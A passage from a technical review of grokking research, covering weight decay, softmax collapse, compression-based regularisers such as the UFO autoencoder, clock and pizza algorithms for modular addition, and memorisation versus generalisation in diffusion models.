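One possible source is noise. Power and colleagues found that the noise in updates from training on random batches helped, as did noise added deliberately. Noise may push a network out of solutions that a small change in the weights would ruin. It is not essential, though, because some of their networks generalised with exact gradients and no added noise when trained on a large share of the table.

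*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. In lazy training, also called the kernel regime, a network only recombines its random initial features, while in rich training the features themselves change. A network that starts lazy, with initial features that suit the task badly, can fit most of the training data early and generalise only once better features develop.

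They controlled this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. Lowering the constant gradually removed the delay, including in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues studied. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which may be why they produced grokking in *Omnigrok*. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) goes further and attributes grokking to badly chosen starting conditions.

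Grokking also depends on dataset size. In one of Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues' experiments, the task was to learn a quadratic function of D input numbers. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. Grokking is possible between these two amounts, where there is enough data for the feature-learning solution but not for the lazy one. The ordinary training loss drives the network to learn features, because the initial features fit the examples imperfectly and the remaining error keeps changing them.

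Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that grokking can happen without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve. Each input contains one weak but perfectly reliable clue to the answer, along with many random numbers. The model quickly fits much of the training data using chance patterns in the random numbers, and learns to rely on the clue much later. With 400 examples, 360 random numbers per input and a clue of strength 0.01, the model reached 95% accuracy on new examples without weight decay. A weight decay of 0.001 prevented this, because the penalty outweighed the benefit of using such a weak clue. When the clue was ten times as strong, the same weight decay did not prevent it.

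This model also has a minimum dataset size that does not depend on weight decay. If there are more random numbers per input than training examples, the model can fit every answer using the random numbers alone, which leaves no error to strengthen its use of the clue. But the clue is in the input from the start, so the model never has to build a new representation or merge two old ones.

### Why weight decay often seems essential

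Many networks on standard grokking tasks stay at chance on test data without weight decay, which is odd if the training loss alone can be enough for grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to rounding errors.

These networks turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor greater than 1 further lowers the loss on fitted examples, because it makes the network more confident without changing any answer. After the network had fitted its data, the gradient pointed largely in the direction that scales up the scores in this way.

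The scores then grow until the computer can no longer add them accurately. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about a ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right answer's score leads by about 17 points, each wrong answer's contribution is too small to change the sum. The computed loss becomes exactly zero, the part of the gradient that strengthens the right answer disappears, and learning stalls. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

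They tested the explanation in several ways. Higher-precision arithmetic postponed the collapse and let networks generalise further. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly made networks grok without weight decay on tasks where they had previously stayed at chance. They also removed the part of each update that only rescaled the existing weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, without memorising first.

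Networks trained on more of the addition table took longer to overfit and made some progress on held-out sums before the collapse, while those trained on little data made none. The apparent critical dataset size in networks without weight decay may therefore be partly due to the limits of computer arithmetic.

The network that grokked modular addition with the modified softmax had output weights concentrated in a few frequencies, much like the networks that add by rotation. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence superficial, and they did not delete those frequencies to test whether the network relied on them. Still, the evidence suggests that orderly structure can form without weight decay to remove what the network memorised.

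Rounding errors also help explain why Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues did not need weight decay. They used squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their target, so the scores could not grow without limit. But limiting the scores is not always enough. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in the same settings.

The famous division run used cross-entropy and ordinary softmax, and it still generalised. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated it in *The Slingshot Mechanism* and found a cycle late in training. The last layer's weights grew rapidly while the earlier layers' features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the weights stopped growing and the features changed quickly. Held-out accuracy tended to jump at these moments, which the researchers call slingshots. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots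 prevent complete softmax collapse, though they consider the mechanism unsettled.

Adam, the variant of gradient descent used in the division run, makes such jumps possible because it divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size plus a small constant, ε. When Thilak and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. But the change also removed most of the ordinary learning, so the failure to generalise may not be due to the loss of slingshots. If a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁷, its update is about 91% of full size with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, but 1% with 10⁻⁵. Slingshots cannot be a general requirement for grokking, because plain gradient descent can also produce grokking, and slingshots did not appear with it.

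Gradient descent on cross-entropy could also favour efficient circuits. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of networks, it keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the size of the weights, even after the network gets every training example right. That is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. In simple linear models this relative lead grows extremely slowly, and rounding errors can stop its growth. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suspect that an effect like this one adds to weight decay when both are present.

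The weight norm does not have to fall for a network to grok. It rose during grokking in Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues' experiments and with the modified softmax. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that the ordinary norm also rose when networks grokked modular addition under other penalties, including one on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours networks with many zero weights. A small norm is only one form of simplicity, and networks can reach a general solution with or without shrinking it.

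### How exact the settings must be

Kumar, Clune and colleagues doubt that grokking will often repair fractured representations, because it may be hard to produce "without just the right settings". The delay before the network generalizes does depend on the settings. More data, smaller starting weights, a smaller output or a fixed norm can each remove it, but the network still learns the rule and does so sooner.

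Learning the rule is less sensitive to training settings, at least on simple arithmetic. Every run on addition modulo 97 learned it across a tenfold range of weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found that weight decay mattered more than the network's architecture once other settings were matched. On permutations, however, Power and colleagues had to keep the learning rate within about a tenfold range.

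The worry is more serious for a model that learns many things at once, since a single strength of weight decay usually applies to all of them. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, a setting that was harmless when the clue was strong was severely harmful when it was weak. If large networks behave similarly, weight decay strong enough to unify common topics might suppress faint patterns in the data.

The forces that can replace weight decay elsewhere may be poor substitutes when a network has two good adders. Better features reduce the training error, but both adders already give the right answers. Preventing softmax collapse keeps the gradient from vanishing but doesn't push the network to merge the adders. Weight decay does favour merging if one shared adder needs smaller weights than two, and the slow pressure towards a larger relative lead might too. Neither the trained skull network nor the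 baseline used by Sheppard and colleagues had weight decay, so neither shows whether it would have joined the separate halves.

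## Training a network to keep its representations regular

Weight decay acts on a network's weights and changes its representation only indirectly. Sheppard and colleagues tried to act on the representation directly by adding a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), to compress the first network's activations. They penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. This penalty doesn't vanish when every answer is right, so in principle it could still push a network with two good adders to change.

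### The main network and its compressor

A UFO is an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after compressing it into a few numbers. This works only if the inputs have a lot in common. If every input is a picture of a circle, three numbers are enough (two for the position and one for the radius), but a picture of random dots has no such short description.

Take one neuron in the main network and record its activation on each of the n examples in a batch. Shift and rescale these activations so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1, and call the resulting list rₖ. The autoencoder returns an approximation, r̂ₖ. For K neurons, the average reconstruction error is:

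L_aux = (1/Kn) Σₖ ‖r̂ₖ − rₖ‖²

The main network trains on this error together with its ordinary loss:

L = L_task + λ(t) L_aux

Here λ(t) is the strength of the penalty at step t. The rescaling prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its activations.

Each training step first updates the main network's weights to lower the combined loss, with the autoencoder held fixed. It then updates the autoencoder's weights, with the main network held fixed.

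A strong penalty at the start could stop the main network from fitting its examples, so λ begins at zero and rises gradually. In the grokking experiments, λ stayed at zero for 250 steps and reached full strength at step 500.

The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Suppose it reconstructs nine activations with an error of 0.1 each and one with an error of 3. That one accounts for 99% of the total squared error, so an autoencoder trained on all ten would mostly learn to reconstruct it better. The main network would then receive little penalty for that activation and little training signal to change it. Leaving the worst cases out of the autoencoder's update prevents this, because the main network's penalty still includes every activation.

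Besides compressing one neuron's activations across many examples, Sheppard and colleagues tried compressing a whole layer's activations on a single example. They also applied both approaches to attention weights, which set how much information an attention head passes from one position to another.

### A tidier butterfly

In the first test, Sheppard and colleagues trained networks with and without a UFO for 50,000 steps to reproduce the Picbreeder butterfly. In the version that compresses one neuron at a time, each neuron's activations form an image of 65,536 pixels, which the autoencoder must rebuild from two numbers and a label for the neuron's layer and type.

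In the successful runs, far more of the neurons had symmetrical activation patterns, and some corresponded to recognisable features of the butterfly. The penalty has no term for symmetry, so this result is encouraging. Both kinds of UFO made the network draw the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, probably because training allowed a little more error in exchange for more regular activations.

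The version that compresses one neuron at a time also produced many near-identical neurons, which is unsurprising because similar patterns are easy to compress together. A network can therefore lower this penalty by duplicating a regular pattern, but having several copies of one mechanism is a mild form of fracture.

Some random starting weights gave much less orderly networks, and poorly chosen settings left the butterfly badly drawn. Sheppard and colleagues show examples of these failures but give no success rate. They judged the activation patterns by eye and report no weight sweeps on the new networks, so we don't know whether changing one weight would move both wings together.

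### Division modulo 97

For a quantitative test, they used the set-up of the original grokking experiment, in which a small transformer learns division modulo 97 from half of the table. Every 1,000 steps they checked whether it got at least 99% of the other half right. They ran each version with eight random seeds.

At a weight decay of 0.03, the median run took 98,000 steps without UFO and 8,000 with the best UFO. The table gives the median for every version, including two controls: an autoencoder trained on all activations, and one that kept its random starting weights.

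| What the autoencoder compresses | Trained on the best-reconstructed activations | Trained on all activations | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron across many divisions | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across many divisions | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs grokked |
| A layer's neurons on one division | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one division | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

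All eight runs grokked within the limit of 150,000 steps in every other case except the first, where seven did.

Training the autoencoder on the best-reconstructed activations beat training it on all of them in every row, as expected from the argument about the odd one out. More surprisingly, when the autoencoder compressed a layer's neurons, most of the benefit required no learned model of regularity. An untrained autoencoder saved 57,000 steps, and a selectively trained one saved 67,000. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a fixed bottleneck pushes a layer's activations to differ between problems in only a few shared ways, which may encourage one algorithm for every problem. For individual attention weights, however, training the autoencoder raised the number of successes from one in eight to all eight.

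The method also worked without weight decay. Plain training then took a median of 1.255 million steps to grok, and the UFO for individual attention weights reduced this to 11,000. However, two of its eight runs had still not grokked after 4 million steps, while all eight plain runs had. Every run grokked with the UFO for a layer's attention weights, which took 16,000 steps, and with the UFO for a layer's neurons, which took 66,000. Only one run grokked with the UFO for individual neurons.

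The comparison with weight decay is less impressive because 0.03 is a weak setting for this kind of task. Sheppard and colleagues chose it partly because the transformer then grokked reliably after about 100,000 steps, leaving plenty of room to measure an improvement. In the addition experiments of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 made networks generalise about six times as fast. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO's settings by trial and error but report no runs with stronger weight decay, which might have achieved much of the same gain. The runs without weight decay are better evidence that the new pressure works on its own.

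### What each step costs

These figures count the transformer's training steps, each of which now includes extra computation for the autoencoder. An autoencoder that compresses one neuron or attention weight at a time needs an input for every possible division, even though a batch covers at most 512 of them. Based on the layer sizes, this autoencoder has about 2.4 million weights, roughly six times as many as the transformer it regularises.

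For attention weights, the autoencoder processes only 40 of them per step. By a rough count, this adds between a tenth and a fifth to the arithmetic per step, which is small next to a twelvefold reduction in steps. For neurons, it has to process 1,024 lists of activations, which at least triples the arithmetic. The neuron version therefore probably takes longer overall, even though it halves the number of steps.

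The version that takes the least compute, an autoencoder for a layer's attention weights, looks the most promising. It has only about 400 weights, yet it cut the median from 98,000 steps to 13,000. It also doesn't need a list of every possible input, which no one could write for a language model. But it assumes that each position in the input always plays the same role, as in "x / y =", so ordinary text would require a different design.

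### Less training from the same data

All these networks trained on the same half of the table, so pressure towards regularity can replace a great deal of training time without new examples. This bears on the original paper on fractured representations, in which Kumar and colleagues expected that repairing a fractured network would probably take a lot of data or computation, if it was possible at all. They suggested that a different kind of learning might avoid the late cleanup. They compared human learning to suddenly realising that two overlapping maps show the same place. A person can then merge the maps without new information, but Kumar and colleagues saw no clear counterpart to this in large language models.

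A UFO is a crude counterpart, since it pushes a network to reorganise what it has learned from the examples it already has. The penalty also acted from close to the start of training. It reached full strength at step 500, and a typical network without a UFO needed several hundred steps to fit its training examples. This supports the suggestion that a network does not have to spend most of its training in a memorised state, at least on this task.

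Modular division is a favourable case because one exact rule covers the whole table. In a subject with many real exceptions, the same pressure toward regularity might smooth out those exceptions, as it slightly smoothed the butterfly's body.

Sheppard and colleagues hope that UFOs will help most where data is scarce, but they never varied the amount of data. A network that learns a rule sooner doesn't necessarily need fewer examples to learn it. An experimenter could test their hope by reducing the training set below the critical size and checking whether a network with a UFO still learns to divide.

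They also did not examine which algorithm the faster networks had learned. The transformer's activations became much easier to compress by the time it grokked, but this is poor evidence of unification because the transformer was trained to make them compressible.

### Other ways to speed up grokking

Grokking can also come much sooner without any penalty on irregular activations. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, started from the idea that the part of the gradient that fluctuates from step to step drives memorisation, while the part that changes slowly drives generalisation. They therefore amplified the slow part:

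ĝ = g + λ · (average of the last w gradients)

Here g is the current gradient and ĝ replaces it in the update. With λ = 5 and w = 100, a transformer learned multiplication modulo 97 in 2,940 steps instead of 39,890. When they switched the method on only after the network had memorised its examples, it took 1,920 steps. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 to the basic version brought the total down to about 790. Using the slow part alone failed, so the network needs both. Storing 100 gradients made each step 2.4 times as slow, but the fastest version still took about a twentieth of the original time. (A later variant keeps a running average instead and needs far less memory.)

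The method most similar to the UFO is in *How to Tame Grokking*, in which Maksim Kazanskii penalises activations that vary in too many directions. The penalty is the sum of μⱼ over all j > d, where μⱼ is the variance along the direction with the j-th largest variance. It does not rescale the activations, so a network can lower it partly by shrinking them. In simple networks without attention, the penalty cut the time to learn addition from about 362,000 steps to 6,900. It sped up transformers only about twofold and made wider ones less likely to grok. At a width of 128, one of five runs grokked with the penalty, while all five did without it.

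Speed-up factors from different experiments are a poor way to rank these methods, as Sheppard and colleagues themselves point out, because the starting points differ so much:

| Method | Task for a transformer | Steps without it | Steps with it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO, no weight decay | Division | 1,255,000 | 11,000 | 114 |
| Grokfast, no weight decay | Multiplication | 39,890 | 2,940 | 14 |
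| Kazanskii's penalty | Addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2 |

The UFO has by far the largest factor, but Grokfast needed fewer steps. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that UFOs "compare favorably", but only runs on the same task with the same settings could establish that.

Comparing methods in the same set-up can still be misleading. Kazanskii ran Grokfast on his own addition task and found it no faster than ordinary training with the same weight decay. But he averaged the gradients over a much longer period than Lee and colleagues recommend, so the settings may be at fault rather than the method. In the same comparison, raising the weight decay to 1 brought the average down to about 27,000 steps.

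Another approach is to give the network a better starting representation. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small network until it began to generalise, then used its embeddings to initialise a larger one. An eight-layer transformer learned modular addition in about a fifth of the usual time, including the time spent training the small network. The small network was only 30% accurate on held-out sums, so the larger network could improve on an imperfect arrangement. In a separate test, embeddings taken before the small network had started to grok were much less useful. Starting from another network's embeddings is a little like inheriting symmetry in Picbreeder.

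Other researchers have changed the architecture or the training rule:

- *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks with built-in limits that match the symmetries of modular addition, which can remove the delay. The designer has to know those symmetries in advance.
- Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, in *Decomposed Learning*, replaced each weight matrix with a product of three matrices and shortened the delay, sometimes to nothing.
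- *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) presents a modified form of gradient descent that learned modular addition and multiplication within a few passes through the data.
- *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can trigger grokking at any point in training.

Because such different changes all make grokking happen earlier, earlier grokking alone does not show that a network's representation has become more unified. The methods may also combine poorly. When Kazanskii combined Grokfast with his own penalty, none of the five runs grokked within 500,000 steps, although every run with either method alone grokked. Sheppard and colleagues, however, think UFOs could complement other methods.

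## How unified a grokked network is

A network that gets every held-out sum right could still be adding in several ways. The best-understood networks trained on modular addition apply the same computation to every pair of inputs, but they run several versions of it in parallel. Whether that counts as one mechanism depends partly on why the network needs the extra versions.

### Why one circle is not enough

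The transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart adds by rotation on five circles at once, each with its own frequency. One circle would do in principle, but the right answer would win by almost nothing. With modulus 113, the right answer scores 1 on the circle with frequency k, and a candidate that is wrong by d scores cos(2πkd/113). Because 113 is prime, kd takes every value from 1 to 112 (modulo 113) as d does. Whatever the frequency, some wrong answer therefore sits one step away from the right one and scores:

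cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998

With a single frequency at a strength of 1, the right answer leads by only about 0.0015. With the network's five frequencies at a strength of 1 each, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59. A single frequency would need a strength of about 6,500 to put the right answer 10 points ahead, whereas five frequencies would need a strength of about 4 each. Greater strength requires larger weights, so weight decay should favour several frequencies over one.

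McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this. If a network uses m random frequencies with modulus n, the right answer leads by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With modulus 113, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving a lead above 0.6. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew the same way. Networks with a single frequency were rare.

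Kumar and colleagues describe the pieces of a fractured concept as redundant mechanisms "separately invoked in different contexts." The five circles don't fit this description, because all of them contribute to every sum, and one alone gives the correct answer too small a lead over the others. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies, the loss rose significantly.

Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 each closely follow a single frequency, and the neurons for each frequency affect the output only at that frequency. Editing the 44 neurons for frequency 14 would therefore leave the other four versions of addition unchanged, which is one drawback the arrangement shares with fracture.

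### The clock and the pizza

Networks that add with perfect accuracy don't all seem to use the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, appeared to use the rotation algorithm, or "clock". Those with constant attention, which only averages the inputs, used an algorithm they called the "pizza".

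An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza algorithm works. The algorithm finds the point halfway between two numbers on the rim. For 3 and 5, this midpoint lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint of 2 and 6 lies in the same direction, but closer to the centre. Doubling that direction gives 8, the sum of each pair. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, and doubling that gives 20, which wraps around to 8.

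A network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the network on every possible input, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not work out how the neurons do it.

The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. In general, the pizza algorithm gives candidate c the score:

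|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle, and the second is the clock's score. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 a pair 29 apart gets less than 3% of the full score. At frequency 2, the same two numbers are close together on the circle, and the pair gets over 99%.

Using several circles therefore helps a pizza network in a second way, since each circle fails on different sums. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8% of all sums right. With three circles, it got most of them right (they report both 91.4% and 99.7%). A pizza network is closer to fracture than a set of clocks is, because each of its circles works well on only part of the table, much like a regional heuristic. However, the network still runs every circle on every sum and adds up the scores, rather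 than using different circles for different sums.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Near the boundary, some networks may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. The numbers formed clean circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study. These percentages depend on the study's strict definition of a clean circle and on the settings it sampled, but they show that the well-understood networks may not be typical.

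Networks that learn different algorithms could each be unified, so the difference between them is not evidence of fracture. A hybrid network is more relevant to holistic unification because it would contain two methods for the same task, although it would run both on every sum.

### Rival descriptions of the same networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They studied all the neurons with a given frequency as a group. The input to each of these neurons is roughly the sum of two waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b:

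cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R)

Here f is the frequency, n is the modulus, and φ_L and φ_R are the shifts of the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's inputs form a filled disc, which is the pizza's set of midpoints. If the shifts vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers proved that neither case can produce the clock's circle.

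They then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. They found that two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in both networks, and that the discs were nearly identical. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence about what enters the neurons, but it doesn't fully explain why the outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the networks partly by how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means none, the pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85. Two networks could form the same disc and still process it differently afterwards.

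A similar dispute concerns permutations. Permutations and modular addition both form groups, in which combining two elements always gives another and every element has an inverse. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that networks learn every group the same way, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead.

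Cosets divide a group into equal blocks. One block might contain every rearrangement of five objects that moves the first object to third place. If the answer is in this block, the network can rule out 96 of the 120 candidates. Identifying a few blocks of other kinds that also contain the answer can leave only one candidate.

McCracken and colleagues propose an abstract algorithm that covers all these cases, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each circle supplies something like an approximate remainder. With modulus 113, the highest-scoring candidates at frequency 14 are the right answer and the numbers 8 or 16 away from it. At frequency 35, the other candidates are 42 or 84 away, so only the right answer is on both lists.

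On this view, the circles are parts of one procedure, and each supplies information the others lack. McCracken and colleagues tested the wave description by replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy often stayed at 100%. When the modulus was 66, the networks were also more likely to learn frequencies that give exact remainders.

But the proposed algorithm is a template that leaves the details open. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search algorithm that programmers can write in different ways, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits could be two very different implementations of it. They did not test groups other than modular addition themselves, so the extension to all groups is a conjecture.

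Whether a network looks unified can depend on how it is described. Any network that adds accurately looks like a single mechanism if the description is "it adds the numbers", and like hundreds if the description lists its neurons. Experiments that change the network are a better guide, because they show which answers depend on the same parts.

### Several operations in one network

A unified factored network should also keep unrelated abilities separate. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) trained small transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time to see how a network accommodates several algorithms. Other networks learned x² + y² as well as these two operations. The operations shared the body of the transformer, but each had its own output layer.

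Every network with weight decay learned all its operations, usually multiplication first. Networks without weight decay learned none of them within the 50,000 to 250,000 steps allowed. Rounding errors could have caused this failure, as they did in many of the networks that Prieto and colleagues studied.

The design tests factoring more than unification. The network receives two numbers and must produce all its answers in one pass, so it can't easily use the same neurons first for the sum and then for the product. A network can multiply by adding exponents, so the same kind of rotation circuit could serve both operations, but the network would probably need two copies, which would not be a fault.

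In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), Xu measured how far the three operations could be damaged separately. For each operation, he identified ten directions in which its loss gradients were largest and removed them from the final weights. He then calculated:

selectivity = (damage to the target − average damage to the others) / (damage to the target + average damage to the others)

A selectivity of 1 means that only the target operation lost accuracy, and 0 means that all the operations lost accuracy equally. The average selectivity was above 0.96 for every combination of network size and weight decay. For example, removing addition's directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other operations by at most about one point.

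Xu describes the circuits as separable in activation space, but his procedure removes directions from the weights. The separate output layers also raise the selectivity score, because damage to addition's own output layer cannot affect multiplication. Within the shared body, selectivity was only 0.65 to 0.88, so the other operations suffered roughly 6% to 21% as much damage as the target, which is good evidence of partial separation.

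Xu also reports that the weights of the output layers were nearly at right angles to each other. This adds little, because each output layer has more than 12,000 weights, and two random lists of that length are almost always nearly at right angles.

Other tests suggest that the operations are entangled in the weights. Xu recorded how the weights moved during training and found that a few directions were enough to rebuild a working network. Deleting any one of the first three directions ruined all three operations. He also split the change in each of the shared body's weight matrices into components and kept only the larger half. The table shows how these results varied with weight decay. The results in the last column come from the smallest networks.

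| Weight decay | Steps to learn addition alongside multiplication | Directions needed for two operations | Directions needed for three operations | Accuracy with half the components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 13,300 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 4% |

Xu concludes that the algorithms are superposed, meaning they occupy overlapping directions in the weights, and that weight decay packs them more tightly. But the trend in the number of directions is uneven and may have a simpler cause. Networks with the weakest decay took about seven times as long to learn as those with the strongest, so their weights had more time to drift.

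The evidence for entanglement is also weaker than it looks. The first direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation in the weights during training, so deleting it would ruin almost any network. The networks with two operations were also so fragile that making the total change in their weights just 5% larger or smaller reduced accuracy to about chance. If almost any large edit breaks every operation, then finding one that does is weak evidence that the operations share a circuit.

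Abilities that share weights can still be separable. If one ability depends on the sum of two weights, u + v, and another on their difference, u − v, then changing either weight alone affects both abilities. But raising both weights by the same amount affects only the first ability, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount affects only the second.

### What a direct test would measure

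A direct test of unification needs one concept in at least two contexts. For example, a network could learn addition modulo 97 with one set of symbols for bricks and another for apples. If it got every held-out sum right in both, an experimenter could then check whether it used the same adder for both or a separate one for each.

One way to test for reuse is to retrain the suspected adder on a new rule, such as a + b + 1, using only brick sums. If apple sums depend on the same adder, their answers should change too. The experimenter should hold the rest of the network fixed, because otherwise the network could learn the new rule by changing only how it encodes brick symbols.

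Another approach is to delete the mechanism behind brick sums. If this also ruins apple sums, while deleting a random part of similar size does not, the two probably share the mechanism. Xu's selectivity score would be useful here, but it would have to be read the opposite way. High selectivity is a good sign between addition and multiplication, because they are different abilities, but between brick sums and apple sums it would be a sign of fracture. The experimenter should record the loss as well as the accuracy, since a spare copy of the adder could keep accuracy at 100% after the deletion.

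The experimenter could also *change single weights*, as Kumar and colleagues did with the skull. In a unified network, changing a weight in the adder should affect brick and apple sums together, just as changing one weight in the evolved skull network opens both sides of the mouth. To test for factoring, the experimenter would check whether unrelated abilities stay the same when that weight changes. The example with u and v shows why changing weights in combination would also be worthwhile.

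Of these tests, removal has the strongest record on grokked networks. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies, Zhong and colleagues isolated circles, and Xu removed directions tied to particular operations. The first two experiments involved one operation in one context, and Xu compared different operations, so none could show whether two contexts share a mechanism. The best evidence for reuse is that one formula fits the scores across a whole addition table, also in a single context. Kumar and colleagues ran their single-weight sweeps on networks that draw pictures. The closest test in these studies of grokked networks is Xu's 5% adjustment, which changed all the weights at once and so could not show what any single weight does.

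## Experiments with many images and many tasks

Grokking experiments usually add data by training on more entries from one finite table, such as the 12,769 sums modulo 113. In the skull thought experiment, the network that learned a single skull already had its whole table, and it still drew the two halves separately. Going from one skull to eight instead adds new tables with different content but the same symmetry.

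As with the brick and apple adders, separate mechanisms become harder to keep only when new kinds of cases are added. Experiments that add new kinds of cases therefore test the conjecture more directly than experiments that fill in one table. Researchers have run such experiments on image generators, transformers that learn many small tasks, and networks that have to combine facts.

### From copied faces to new ones

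A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that researchers add to its training images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained networks of this kind on between 1 and 100,000 photographs of faces. For each training set size, they trained two networks on sets with no images in common, then started both from the same noise.

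| Training images per network | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image, with some distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face from both networks |

As the training set grew, the networks became better at removing noise from new faces and generally worse at removing it from the faces they had trained on. At 100,000 images, they did equally well on both. This differs from modular addition, where a network that groks keeps answering its training examples correctly.

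The difference arises because copying gives the lowest possible training loss for a diffusion model. Suppose the network receives a noisy image y and has trained on the images x₁ to x_K. The guess with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of the training images:

f(y) = Σₖ pₖxₖ, with pₖ proportional to exp(−‖y − xₖ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the noise level. When σ is small, almost all the weight falls on the closest training image, so a network that computed this average exactly would reproduce that image. A network that produces new faces has a higher training loss than one that computes the average exactly.

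In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) examined the change in finer steps by training diffusion models on 38 dataset sizes for each of four image collections. They sorted the generated images into three groups. A memorised image matches a training image. A "spurious" image matches no training image, but the model generates it repeatedly. A generalised image matches neither the training images nor anything else the model has generated. As the dataset grew, the share of memorised images fell and the share of generalised images rose, with a brief peak of spurious images in between. The change was gradual, and a model trained on 7,310 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, still produced all three kinds.

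A simpler experiment, with points on a circle as training data, shows how the spurious images arise. A model trained on two points reproduced them. One trained on nine also generated a few isolated points that were not in the data, and one trained on 1,000 could generate points all around the circle.

One of the spurious images is a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set had many shirts with two sleeves and many with none. A network that handled the sleeves separately could easily make this mistake, while a network with one mechanism for both should be less likely to. One image isn't enough to tell which kind of network produced it, but an experimenter looking for fracture could count such errors at each dataset size.

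### Two networks can agree and still be fractured

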